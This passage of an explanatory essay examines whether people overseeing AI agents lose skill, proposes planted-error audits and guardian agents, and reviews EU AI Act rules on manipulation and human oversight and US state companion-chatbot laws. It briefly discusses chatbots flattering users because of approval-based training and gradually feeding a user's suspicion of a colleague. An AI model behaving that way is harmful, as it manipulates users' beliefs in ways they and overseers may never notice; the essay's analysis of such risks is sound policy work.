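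This doesn't necessarily show poor oversight, because the script worked and an engineer can check a spreadsheet without counting functions. The study also had no comparison group that wrote the script by hand. A loss of attention within one task is different from a loss of ability over months. Neither study tested the same overseers before and after long use, so the claim that oversight degrades the overseer has the same gap as the argument's stronger claim. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the Polish colonoscopy study, but the Norwegian one found no such decline.

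These recommendations are useful even if the decline turns out to be small, because several don't depend on overseers noticing that their own judgement has slipped. An organisation can rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure that whoever approves the output doesn't benefit from approving it. It can also check its records for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or an overseer who disagrees with the agent less and less.

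Those signs are ambiguous, since the agent may have improved or the overseer may have become faster. Planted errors can help resolve the ambiguity. Airports use them by inserting images of dangerous objects into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners check. Suppose an overseer normally misses 10% of planted errors. She would miss five or more out of 20 only about 4% of the time, but about 76% of the time if her miss rate rose to 30%. Twenty planted errors would therefore usually reveal the change with few false alarms.

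Someone who doesn't rely on the agent has to choose which errors to plant in the work, or the test will only cover mistakes that the agent and its overseer already recognise. That person also has to remove every planted error before the work is used.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that other AI systems, which they call guardian agents, could watch for signs of failing oversight. A program that counts missed errors or measures review times needs little judgement. One that has to decide whether a review was good may share the first agent's blind spots, and someone would need to test it too.

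Monitoring overseers can backfire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to evaluate staff. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. An overseer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the window open while she does something else. Planted errors are harder to game this way, although staff may learn to recognise them.

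### Manipulation under EU law

The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

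This ban covers techniques that people can't perceive, so it does not depend on the user noticing anything. A technique's effect on behaviour can be enough, without proof that anyone intended it. But the word "purposefully" may exclude flattery that emerged from training on approval, so the wording only partly settles whether manipulation has to be intended. The ban also requires significant harm, which excludes more cases. Half a point of extra suspicion each week would not meet that requirement, although the man might lose his job because of the accumulated suspicion.

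To prove an effect, an authority would need to know how people would have behaved otherwise, which again requires a baseline or a comparison group. The rules on enforcing the ban have applied only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for cases to show what evidence is enough.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) considered whether the AI Act deals adequately with AI companions and self-help chatbots. It concluded that the most harmful ones may already fall under Article 5, and that most self-help chatbots are outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission plans to monitor them and collect more evidence before it proposes changes.

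Some of the European Commission's current evidence is poorly suited to detecting slow feedback loops. It consulted a database of 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, drawn mostly from media coverage, which misses loops that nobody notices. Even Torres's episode reached The New York Times only in June 2025, after the period the database covers. The Commission acknowledges that such databases are incomplete, and it also consulted governments and the public. But people can't report an influence they haven't recognised, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that these loops are rare.

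### Human oversight under EU law

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Providers must supply each system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, detect anomalies, disregard its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. This is based on the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

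Nearly all of these duties, including using the stop button, depend on the overseer noticing a problem. Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since warning people about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence on their opinions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. It also finds the duty of awareness hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a warning exists, but would find it much harder to establish whether an overseer was aware of the bias while working.

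Article 14 has one stronger rule, for certain remote biometric identification systems such as face recognition. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The second person can catch what the first misses, unless both defer to the same match score. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate.

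The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Annex III includes recruitment, so the recruiter's assistant would probably be covered from then on. The man's chatbot would not be covered, because the list doesn't include general conversation about colleagues.

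The same amendment rewrote the EU AI Act's rule on AI literacy but left the ban on manipulation and the text of Article 14 unchanged. Under the new wording, companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer could meet this duty with a training course and never test whether staff judge AI output better afterwards. Article 14's broader requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" leaves more room for such tests. A regulator could ask a provider for results from tests with planted errors, although the article doesn't mention them.

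### Companion chatbots under US state law

New York and California have laws about companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires operators to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. Operators must also have a way to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

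California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a similar disclosure when a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Operators need a protocol for suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year on their crisis referrals. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue.

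The reminders work only if users draw some conclusion from them. The man already knows that he is talking to software, so the three-hour notices wouldn't help him, and neither would ChatGPT's break reminders. The right to sue is also useful only if a person recognises an injury and connects it with the chatbot. Crisis protocols don't depend on the user seeing a problem, because the operator has to act either way. Like ChatGPT's safety summaries, however, they wouldn't detect a growing suspicion of a colleague.
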